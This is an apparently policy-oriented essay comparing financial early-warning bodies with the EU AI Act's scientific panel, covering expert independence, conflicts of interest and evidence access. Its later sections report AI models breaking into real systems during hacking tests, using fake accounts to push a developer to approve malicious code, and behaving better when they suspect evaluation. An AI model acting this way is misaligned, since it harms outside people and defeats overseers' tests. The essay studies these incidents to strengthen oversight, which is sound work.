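Credit Suisse had been on the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) list of systemically important banks since the first list in 2011, so regulators already knew that its failure would matter. At the end of 2022, its main capital ratio was 14.1%, well above the requirement.

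Credit Suisse's problem was trust. It had been through a long series of scandals, and in 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. Clients withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss central bank and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, said the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over, with public money as a backstop.

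FINMA was well informed about Credit Suisse's problems. It later reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank from 2018 to 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risks. It argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers, which did not include fining banks. The failure was in follow-up, and perhaps also in judgement, since capital ratios react slowly and clients can leave in a few days.

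The FSB's list had a limited effect. Because Credit Suisse was on it, the bank held extra capital and had a plan for an orderly failure. The Swiss authorities chose a merger over using that plan, although the FSB concluded later in 2023 that the plan would have been workable.

### Alarms that no crisis followed

In September 2016 the BIS reported that China's credit-to-GDP gap, the measure of unusually fast borrowing described earlier, was about 30 points in the first quarter, three times the usual danger level. In March 2018 BIS economists flagged Canada and Hong Kong as well as China. Such signals are supposed to come at most about five years before a crisis. None of the three had a banking crisis in that time, so under a mechanical scoring rule all three warnings would count as false alarms.

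Calling the signal a false alarm seems too simple for China. The government began a campaign against risky lending soon after the 2016 figure, and the gap more than halved in about three years. In 2019 officials took over Baoshang, a mid-sized bank, and in 2021 the property developer Evergrande defaulted. The state also controls most of the large banks and can have them keep lending to troubled borrowers, so a credit boom there may end in years of slow growth without a bank run. Whether the signal was false depends on whether such a slowdown counts as a crisis. Canada looks much more like a false alarm.

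The housing warnings from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) are harder to judge. House prices in Germany and Sweden fell by more than a tenth after interest rates rose in 2022, but banks in both countries coped, and no country the ESRB warned has since had a banking crisis caused by housing. However, the ESRB warned of "medium-term vulnerabilities" without giving a date or probability, so the absence of a crisis can never prove the warnings wrong.

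The ESRB's general warning of 2022 shows the difficulty even better. The board adopted it on 22 September, the day before the British tax announcement, and published it a week later, the day after the Bank of England stepped in. It stated that extreme scenarios had become significantly more likely. Over the next six months the gilt crisis continued and SVB and Credit Suisse collapsed, but all three events happened outside the EU, whose financial system was the subject of the warning. The ESRB was right about the conditions, but no supervisor could have told from the warning where to look.

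None of the four companies whose FSOC designations were withdrawn has failed since its release, but that doesn't show the designations were false alarms. FSOC never predicted that the companies would fail. It claimed that their distress could do wide damage if it happened, which is why it didn't consider likelihood in the MetLife case. GE Capital's designation was not a false alarm, because the company became much smaller and safer. The record since release can't settle whether the three insurers' designations were false alarms.

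### How success can look like a false alarm

A warning may prompt the action that stops it from coming true. For example, if a board warns 100 countries with dangerous credit booms, and effective action cuts each country's chance of a crisis from 40% to 20%, such action in all 100 would prevent 20 crises on average.

| Governments that act | Expected crises | Warnings that look false |
|---|---|---|
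| None | 40 | 60 |
| Half | 30 | 70 |
| All | 20 | 80 |

When governments act on more of the board's warnings, the warnings do more good but the board appears less accurate. A board that cared only about its accuracy score would therefore want governments to ignore it.

Researchers have a few ways around this, none fully satisfactory. They can add near misses to the list of crises by hand, as the ESRB's experts did, but they then have to guess what would have happened. They can also compare countries that acted with countries that didn't, which in the middle row would show crises in 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. But the two groups have to be alike to begin with. The comparison understates the benefit of acting if governments act mainly where the danger is greatest, and overstates it if cautious governments act in countries that were fairly safe anyway.

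A third way is to look for smaller effects than preventing a crisis. From 2000 Spain made its banks build up a buffer of reserves in good times to cover losses in bad ones. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues used records of individual loans to compare banks that the rules had affected to different degrees. They found that a buffer one percentage point larger meant about 9 percentage points more credit to companies once the crisis came. Spain still had a severe banking crisis and borrowed from its European partners in 2012 to rescue its banks. The policy would look like a failure in a simple table of crises, but the loan records show that it reduced the damage. IMF staff praised the Spanish rules before the crisis but did not suggest them to Ireland or the United Kingdom, which had similar booms.

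In their 2024 report, the ESRB's reviewers made the bolder claim that national authorities act pre-emptively because they know a warning will come if there is a threat. This is plausible but also convenient for the board, because its best successes would then produce no warnings to count. Outsiders could check the claim if the ESRB published, after a few years, the draft warnings it dropped because a government had acted first.

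### Whether warnings have done harm

Officials often worry that a public warning will cause the crisis it describes. Almost all the national government officials whom the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed thought the IMF had to be careful about this. IMF staff therefore sometimes delivered their most sensitive messages privately and orally. Some officials who received these messages admitted they could no longer remember what staff had told them, because nobody had written it down.

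The best-known example of harm from a public warning is IndyMac, a California mortgage lender. In June 2008, US senator Charles Schumer published letters to regulators that questioned the bank's health. Customers withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the bank's regulator blamed Schumer when it closed the bank in July. The Treasury's inspector general later traced the failure mainly to IndyMac's own risky lending, so the letters probably hastened the failure by weeks or months.

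Schumer had named a single bank whose customers could withdraw their money at once. Rajan's speech, the BIS report of June 2007, the FPC's 2018 assessment and the ESRB's housing warnings were about markets, countries or practices, and no run or market panic followed them. That doesn't prove they were harmless, since a warning can also discourage sound lending in ways that are hard to see. But fear of causing a panic is a much better reason to be discreet about a named bank than about a credit boom.

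The IMF's warnings about the dollar did some harm by taking up attention. In 2007 the IMF adopted a decision on surveillance that made staff concentrate on exchange rates. In Latvia, where staff had been warning clearly and correctly about overheating and weak banks, the new emphasis caused a rift with the government just before the crisis. The IMF also delayed its regular reviews of several other countries while staff argued about how to apply the decision.

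### The cases side by side

| Case | Detection | Judgement | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF on rich countries' banks, 2004–07 | Mostly worked | Failed | Failed inside the IMF | Missed danger |
| Rajan and the BIS, 2002–07 | Worked | Mostly right, with hedges | Failed | Correct warning, little response |
| IMF on the dollar, 2004–07 | Real imbalances | Failed | Took staff away from other risks | False alarm |
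| British pension funds, 2018–22 | Worked | Shock too small | Slow | Danger foreseen but not averted |
| SVB, 2023 | Worked in part | Failed | Slow | Missed danger |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Worked | Mostly worked | Failed | Danger known but not averted |
| China's credit gap, 2016 | Worked | Disputed | Strong | Crisis prevented, postponed or never likely |
| Canada's credit gap, 2018 | Real debt | Probably failed | Limited | Probable false alarm |
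| ESRB housing warnings, 2016–21 | Worked | Impossible to score | Mixed | No banking crisis so far |
| FSOC's three insurers, 2013–18 | Worked | Disputed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |

In every case that ended badly, someone in an official body had described the central weakness while there was still time to act, though often without knowing how bad it was or where it would first cause a failure. The damage came from colleagues who dismissed the danger as too unlikely, thresholds and stress tests set in calmer times, and authorities that acted slowly or lacked the necessary powers.

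The table probably makes detection look better than it was. After a disaster, investigators search the files for correct warnings and usually find some, but nobody searches for false alarms after a quiet year. It is therefore hard to know how many equally alarming memos officials in 2005 or 2018 would have had to take seriously in order to act on the right one.

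## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the experts

Hiring cleverer economists would not have cured the IMF's self-censorship or groupthink before 2008, because neither came from a lack of ability.

Experts can depend on the government that appoints them, on the industry that funds their research or might hire them, or on colleagues whose respect they want. An expert who is free of one of these pressures may still face another. A former bank executive may owe ministers nothing and still think like a banker, while a career official with no ties to banks may fear the minister. Removing one pressure can also increase another. A body that excludes everyone with ties to industry has to recruit from a smaller group, whose members are more likely to have trained together and to agree.

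### Ministers, central bankers and outsiders

FSOC is closer to government than the other financial bodies. The US president can dismiss its chair, the Treasury Secretary, at any time. Supreme Court rulings in 2020 and 2021 gave the president the same power over the heads of the consumer finance and housing finance agencies, who are also voting members of FSOC. FSOC's majority can therefore change soon after an election, which helps explain why its guidance on designation keeps changing.

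The insurance expert on FSOC has a fixed six-year term and no agency to run. Roy Woodall, who held the post in 2014, cast the only vote against designating MetLife. Woodall had regulated insurers and worked for them, so his dissent could reflect expertise, sympathy for the industry or both, and a fixed term protects dissent whatever its motive.

The ESRB is further from ministers, but central bankers hold 29 of its 37 votes (27 national governors and two ECB officials). Its Advisory Scientific Committee has 15 outside experts, mostly academics, but only the chair and two vice-chairs vote on the board. The ESRB's reviewers value its secretariat as an impartial check on members' national biases. The secretariat is plausibly impartial in a dispute about German or Spanish house prices, but less so if the ECB's low interest rates are part of the problem, because the ECB supplies the secretariat.

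Outsiders have the most weight on the British FPC. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints five of them for three-year terms, renewable once, and the law allows their removal only on grounds such as long absence, bankruptcy and unfitness. They come from outside the Bank of England but have often worked in finance. Richard Sharp had spent two decades at Goldman Sachs before joining the committee, and Martin Taylor had run Barclays.

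| | FSOC | ESRB | FPC | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Treasury Secretary | President of the ECB | Governor of the Bank of England | A member whom the panel recommends and the Commission appoints |
| Votes held by outside experts | 1 of 10 | 3 of 37 | 5 of 12 | 60 of 60 |
| Their term | Six years | Four years, renewable | Three years, renewable once | Two years, renewable |
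| Who supplies the staff | Treasury | ECB | Bank of England | AI Office and Joint Research Centre |

### Which committees are readier to act

Cheng Hoon Lim and colleagues (2013) at the IMF measured how long authorities in 39 countries took to respond when financial risks built up, to see whether the make-up of a committee affects what it does. Countries that put the central bank in charge responded faster, though the researchers called this evidence preliminary.

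Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang (2020) found that countries with stronger committees, and fewer agencies on them, were more likely to have used the countercyclical capital buffer. Their decisions also followed credit growth more closely. Countries were even more likely to have used the buffer if the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly. This doesn't fit well with the IMF result, perhaps because the two studies looked at different tools. Countries that worry about financial risk may also be more likely both to build strong committees and to act early, in which case the committees explain less of the difference.

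Karsten Müller (2023) examined 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that authorities were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit shortly before a vote. The pattern was stronger where political interference was more likely, and weak for rules aimed at banks, which few voters notice. Independence from ministers therefore seems to matter most for measures that the public would feel at once, such as withdrawing a popular chatbot.

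Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2009) found that external members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee dissented more often than the Bank's own officials, usually because they wanted lower rates. This doesn't show that outsiders are more willing to warn of risks, since their dissents mostly favoured the more comfortable policy.

### How the Commission fills the panel

The European Commission selects every member of the EU's scientific panel, though no minister or Commission official sits on it. The Commission's regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each EEA country should have between one and three members, if it has suitable applicants.

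According to the European Commission's list of members, every EU country has at least one expert on the panel, as do Iceland and Norway, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Eleven members, one fewer than the limit, come from elsewhere, including two Americans and one Chinese researcher. The quotas prevent any one country's nationals from dominating the panel, but they would also have excluded a fourth German, however well qualified.

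Members do not represent their countries. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, they may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether people think alike. The University of Cambridge reports that five panel members, including the chair, are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Another ten belong to or have ties with the European research network ELLIS (ELLIS, 2026). Membership of ELLIS reveals little about anyone's views on risk because the network covers laboratories across the continent, but belonging to the same research centre is a closer tie.

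Some members also advise other bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio argued that the incident raises serious questions about how companies train AI agents. The EU panel discussed the summer's incidents 18 days later. Officials should not count agreement between the two panels as two fully independent opinions, although having already reached a view does not by itself give a scientist a conflict of interest.

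The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by a majority of its members, and the Commission appoints them. Members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The regulation has no procedure for cases where the Commission prefers someone else. By contrast, the Act's Advisory Forum elected its two co-chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, as Uuk reported.

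Other bodies in the table also depend on borrowed staff, but the panel's position is more awkward than the ESRB's. Most ESRB recommendations go to national authorities, whereas every panel alert goes to the AI Office, which helps run the panel's secretariat. The AI Office may therefore learn of an alert while members are still drafting it. That could help members fix mistakes early, or give officials time to talk them out of issuing it.

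### Alerts on members' own time

Under Article 9 of the regulation, the Commission pays members who serve as rapporteur or contributor on tasks that the AI Office has requested. Everyone else gets travel expenses and, in some cases, a subsistence allowance. Members may start an alert on their own initiative, but this work appears to be unpaid because the AI Office has not requested it.

The AI Office could presumably request an alert, because the Act lists alerts among the panel's tasks, and the experts who drafted it would then qualify for pay. But officials who request an alert already share the suspicion behind it, and experts would still not be paid for alerts the officials had not requested.

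The panel's rules of procedure do not appear to be public yet. They might clarify what counts as a request, but they could hardly create a right to be paid that Article 9 doesn't give.

If three members each need ten days to test a model, write up the results and answer the AI Office's questions, they do 30 days of unpaid work between them, on top of their other jobs. A professor may be able to count the time as research, but someone at a small non-profit may have to take leave.

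### Losing a seat

The Commission may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office, which receives the members' alerts, can also dismiss members for breaking the independence rules. That gives it some power over them, although neither it nor the Commission can lawfully dismiss a member for sending an unwelcome alert.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also allows the dismissal of members "no longer capable of contributing effectively", which is a vaguer ground. The phrase is probably meant for members who stop attending. If the Commission used it against a troublesome member, that member could argue that a call for applicants cannot add to the grounds in the regulation.

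A breach of confidentiality is a more realistic ground for dismissal. If the AI Office closed an alert without explanation and an expert who had helped write it described its contents to a newspaper, the Commission could dismiss that expert.

The Commission could also wait for members' terms to expire, then renew the members it likes and replace the others without having to show that anyone did anything wrong. All 60 members received two-year terms in June 2026, so all the terms expire in mid-2028. The regulation does not limit the number of renewals, so a member who wants to stay always faces another renewal decision, while an outside member of the FPC faces only one.

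### Jobs, grants and shares

Article 10 of the regulation bars members from working for or having a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) put the rule more simply, requiring experts to "remain independent of any AI provider". A closing phrase in Article 10 appears to limit the ban to ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Some limit is necessary, because a ChatGPT subscription is a contract with OpenAI, and former employees of AI companies usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements. In practice, officials have to decide which contracts matter.

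Many other ties are outside the ban, although applicants have to declare most of them.

| Tie to an AI company | Banned during the term? | Must the member declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current job or consultancy | Yes | Yes |
| Job or consultancy in the past five years | No | Yes |
| Grant or other support to the member or their research institution in the past five years | Not in itself | Yes |
| Shares worth over €10,000, or carrying at least 5% of the votes | No | Yes |
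| Smaller shareholding | No | Only if it could seem to undermine independence |
| Contract between the company and the member's employer | Not expressly | Yes, if it counts as research support or could seem to undermine independence |
| Job after leaving the panel | No | Only if it is already planned |

The most surprising omission from the rules is any limit on owning shares in AI companies. A member who earned €2,000 from an AI company for a week's advice would probably break the rules, while one who held €200,000 of its shares would only have to declare them. The Commission's departments could still treat the shares as a conflict of interest and reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work and votes.

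The Commission publishes the members' declarations in one document with their biographies, though it promised in the call to take measures to keep the forms out of search results. The form has no column for amounts, so unless a member volunteers the figure, readers can learn that a company supported a professor's laboratory but not whether it paid for a workshop or for half the staff.

Members' past work matters in this field because it can tie them to AI companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and has done some of this work with OpenAI. These ties do not show how they would vote. Hilton, for example, signed a 2024 open letter calling on AI companies to let current and former staff speak publicly about risks.

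The Commission is less strict with some of its other advisers. Days after appointing the panel, it drew criticism over conflicts of interest for choosing Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the engineering company Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

### What strict exclusion would cost

*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that the best AI experts often have some ties to industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to test models. It argues that this is acceptable if enough panel members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

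Few AI experts have no industry ties. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) examined the funding of AI researchers at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could establish had taken money from large technology companies. The Abdallas saw this as a reason for alarm and compared it with the tobacco industry's funding of science. It also means that a ban on experts who had received such grants would exclude many candidates.

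Drug regulation offers better evidence on whether ties affect votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. At 73% of the meetings, at least one participant declared a conflict of interest, but leaving out those people's votes would not have changed the result of any meeting.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 members of such committees over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. For members who sat on that company's advisory boards and no competitor's, the odds were about five times as high. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Companies may recruit scientists who already like their products, so the money may not have caused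 the votes. Still, these results support treating a stake in one company much more severely than grants from several.

The argument about the panel's impartiality as a group has a legal weakness. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, cites a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert who had advised the medicines agency had ties to a rival product. The drug's maker did not have to prove that the expert was biased. An AI company could use the same reasoning to challenge a restriction that followed an alert, especially if someone who had voted for the alert owned shares in a competitor.

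Excluding members from a vote has a cost of its own, because an excluded member, like an absent one, in effect votes no. In the earlier example, in which each member has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model, the figures would be:

| Members excluded | Members who can vote | Chance of 31 yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 93% |
| 5 | 55 | 76% |
| 10 | 50 | 45% |

The AI Office helps decide which members have a conflict of interest, so it could block an alert through ten exclusions, each of them defensible. An alert would also be harder to issue against a company that had given grants to many members' laboratories, even if every member behaved properly.

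### Protecting an unwelcome alert

A simple fix for the voting problem is to require a majority of only the members allowed to vote. With ten members excluded, an alert would need 26 votes out of 50, and in the example the chance of sending one would rise from 45% to 90%. The Commission would probably have to amend the regulation to allow this. It could also have someone outside the AI Office decide on conflicts, company by company, at the start of each term. Members would then know who could vote on an alert about an OpenAI model before anyone drafted the alert.

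Paying members for alerts they start themselves would be cheap. The Commission could fund, say, 100 days of this work a year and let the chair allocate them. A fixed budget would also prevent anyone from drafting alerts for the money.

Longer terms are harder to design well. If members served a single four-year term and a quarter of them left each year, none would need to please the Commission to win renewal, and the Commission could replace only 15 members a year. But hands-on knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and the panel would lose its best members along with the rest. Allowing one renewal, as for FPC members, is a reasonable compromise, particularly if terms are staggered.

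The panel could also appoint the head of its secretariat for a five-year term, renewable once, as the ESRB's reviewers want the ESRB's board to do. A smaller change would be to have only Joint Research Centre staff help with alerts, so that nobody from the AI Office saw a draft before the vote. Those staff would still work for the Commission, but not for the office that receives the alert.

Members may also want to hide their individual votes from the people who decide whether to reappoint them. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less disagreement with the chairman after 1993, when they learned that the public would eventually see full transcripts of their meetings. The panel could give the AI Office its reasons, the vote count and any dissenting arguments, but withhold names until the members' terms had ended.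 This would make it harder to notice someone voting to protect a former employer, so the panel should adopt it only once it has a reliable way to resolve conflicts of interest before the vote.

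## What evidence the experts can obtain

Experts with secure seats and no conflicts of interest still need evidence before they can send an alert. Financial-stability boards work mainly from data that firms must already file. The EU's scientific panel receives no regular data about AI models, so its members must request it through the AI Office, test models themselves or rely on what others publish.

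### How financial boards get their data

Banks and insurers send their supervisors regular returns on standard forms, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A bank reports its capital, loans, losses and funding under the same definitions as every other bank, so supervisors can compare banks with one another and track each bank over time.

In the United States, the Office of Financial Research can also demand data that no regulator has. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, its director can subpoena a financial company after consulting the company's regulator and finding in writing that the Office needs the data. A court can enforce the subpoena. The Office can also write rules that require regular reporting. For years, regulators knew little about one large market in which dealers and hedge funds borrow cash against government bonds, because the two sides deal directly and no clearing house records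 the loans. In 2024, the Office adopted a rule that requires the biggest participants to report these loans every day.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) depends more on other authorities for its data. According to its 2024 review, it automatically receives data on derivatives, securities lending, investment funds and individual bank loans, but it has to ask the European supervisory authorities for the reports that banks and insurers regularly file. It must explain why the data matter for the financial system and, if it wants figures on a named firm, why that firm matters. The supervisory authority can then ask for more justification, though the ESRB has always got the data in the end.

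The reviewers still found the process cumbersome and slow. In the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023, the board lacked the balance-sheet data it needed to see how risks to banks' and insurers' assets interacted with risks to their funding. During the energy crisis of early 2022 it had no immediate access to data on orders that traders had placed but not yet completed, so it could not analyse what was happening in the market.

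Having to justify a request also limits what the board can find, because it must already know roughly where the danger is. Analysts with automatic access can find dangers they were not looking for. Before March 2023, few people would have called Silicon Valley Bank systemically relevant. The reviewers cited that month's turmoil as a reason to stop requiring justifications, and backed a proposal to make the sharing automatic.

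### Asking a company through the AI Office

The panel has to do much more than the ESRB to get data. Under Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, only the rapporteur for a task can make a request, and at least a third of the panel's members, 20 of 60, must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the data and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The AI Office weighs this against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.

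The two weeks are the only fixed period in the procedure. With plausible guesses for the rest, a request might go like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rapporteur submits a request that 20 members have authorised |
| 10 | The AI Office asks for more detail |
| 17 | The rapporteur answers, and a new two-week period begins |
| 31 | The AI Office agrees |
| 38 | The Commission sends the request to the company |
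| 66 | The company answers, four weeks later |
| 73 | The rapporteur gets access |

In autumn 2026, Anthropic released two successive versions of its strongest model, Claude Mythos, about ten weeks apart. On this timetable, the data on one version would arrive as the next came out.

The necessity test is particularly hard to meet when the panel wants data for an alert. The panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a danger, so the AI Office could reply that members who already have one can send the alert without the data, and that members who don't have no grounds for requesting it. A good request would therefore explain what the data would change. For example, members might have seen a model break into a simulated network and need the company's logs to find out whether it has tried to break into real ones.

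If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. They must describe how they will keep the material safe, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. They must also promise to use the data only for the purpose they stated, so if they asked for test results to help design a benchmark and found something alarming, they could not simply put it in an alert.

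These limits protect trade secrets, but an alert needs 31 votes, and at least 28 would have to come from members who had not seen the documents. The three readers could presumably share their conclusions, but the other members could not check them for mistakes, such as a misread log.

The AI Office must regularly tell member states, through the AI Board, which requests it has received and how it decided them, so governments would notice if it kept refusing them.

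### Alerts without a rapporteur

Members who draft an alert on their own initiative may be unable to use this procedure, because they are not automatically rapporteurs. The Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each of the panel's tasks, but is not required to.

Alerts are among those tasks, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the rules allow a data request in support of an alert, provided the Commission has appointed one of the alert's drafters as rapporteur. The rules are inconsistent about who appoints rapporteurs. Article 7 gives this job to the Commission in consultation with the chair, Article 15 mentions a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and the preamble has the chair and the secretariat appoint one together.

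The drafters could argue that the AI Act gives the panel as a whole the right to request data, and that an implementing regulation can set rules for how the panel uses this right but cannot take it away. I think this argument is reasonable, but settling it could easily take longer than writing the alert.

It would be simpler to ask the Commission to appoint one of the drafters as rapporteur. The AI Office would then learn about the alert, and which evidence the drafters lacked, before the vote. A data request already needs the support of 20 members, so the Commission could remove most of the uncertainty by promising to appoint a rapporteur whenever 20 members asked for one.

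Otherwise, the drafters can send the alert with the evidence they have and leave the AI Office to request the rest under its own powers. This fits the idea that an alert starts an investigation, but it works only if the AI Office wants to investigate. The regulation also gives the panel no general right to see what companies send in reply to the Commission's own requests. Members who helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 were not entitled to read the answers.

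### What companies report about themselves

Companies know far more about their models than anyone else. Those that signed the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk, and some also publish long reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as one limitation that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

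These reports can contain unwelcome news. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. Such a change is informative, but readers can't check either rating without the internal evidence behind it.

A company can also miss things in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. In August, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff found a batch of transcripts they had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude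 review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Nobody outside the company could have done that search. But the fourth case came to light, seven months late, because Anthropic was preparing to show its files to an outsider. This is a good argument for outside access even when a company is cooperating.

### Incidents that companies need not report

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

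*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which it did, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. One reason is that the Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model breaks out of a test and an engineer stops it before it does damage, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

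Such near misses may be the most useful evidence for a panel that is supposed to act before anyone gets hurt. They are also likely to be much more common than disasters, so members could use them to check their forecasts. But incident reports go to the AI Office, and the implementing regulation does not require the Office to pass them on to the panel.

### Testers outside the companies

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release and publishes some of its results. In 2026 it gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then paused its most dangerous hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*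 (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests in real time. A panel that relied on the institute's results would have had a gap of almost two months in its evidence.

Private evaluators get varying amounts of access. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that progress was roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

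METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR relied mainly on the company's information and its own knowledge of earlier models, supplemented by its own tests. According to METR's November summary on Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The conclusions may still be right, but a panel member who cited METR and Anthropic as independent sources would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

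The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the AI Office's plan to assess evaluators more systematically. The Office would score them on their qualifications and on their independence from the provider's management, finances and operations, but a high score would not give them access to anything.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

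In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station at big banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

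Access to internal information matters. METR's November summary on Mythos 5.2 refers readers to a separate assessment for METR's broader view of how far Anthropic has automated its AI research. METR had much more internal information for that assessment.

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are in a weaker position than bank examiners, though. A bank examiner works for the authority that supervises the bank and does not need the bank's permission to be there. The assessors depend on an agreement with the company and cannot make it fix anything. Even legal powers may not be enough, as the 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse showed.

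The companies' rights to redact and delay have legitimate uses. A report on how a model evades its monitors could help people who want to evade those monitors. But a six-week delay might last until the company had released the model, and a redaction could remove the detail that would have persuaded 31 panel members. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and whether reports could state what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. Such a statement would help the panel a lot, because an assessor could say, without revealing the method, that the redacted pages supported a finding of danger.

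The panel would benefit even more if assessors could report an urgent danger directly to the AI Office without waiting for the company's approval. At present, the panel may be unable to obtain relevant evidence even when one of its members has ties to the assessor that holds it. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, but Apollo presumably could not share with the panel anything it learns in confidence at OpenAI.

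### Models that suspect a test

Better access does not help much if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

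A model that considers that it might be in a test may still act as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring whether this awareness changes behaviour. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29% for how often an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test. That figure measures something different from the audit's figures, so comparing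 them doesn't show a rise.

Experts already disagree about how to interpret the same behaviour. In the UK institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

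Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous and that safe models pass a behaviour test 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes 30% of the time if it behaves as it normally would, but 95% of the time, as often as a safe model, if it detects the test and behaves safely.

| How often a dangerous model notices and behaves itself | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
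|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 3.4% |
| In 48% of tests | 61% | 6.7% |
| In 96% of tests | 92% | 9.8% |

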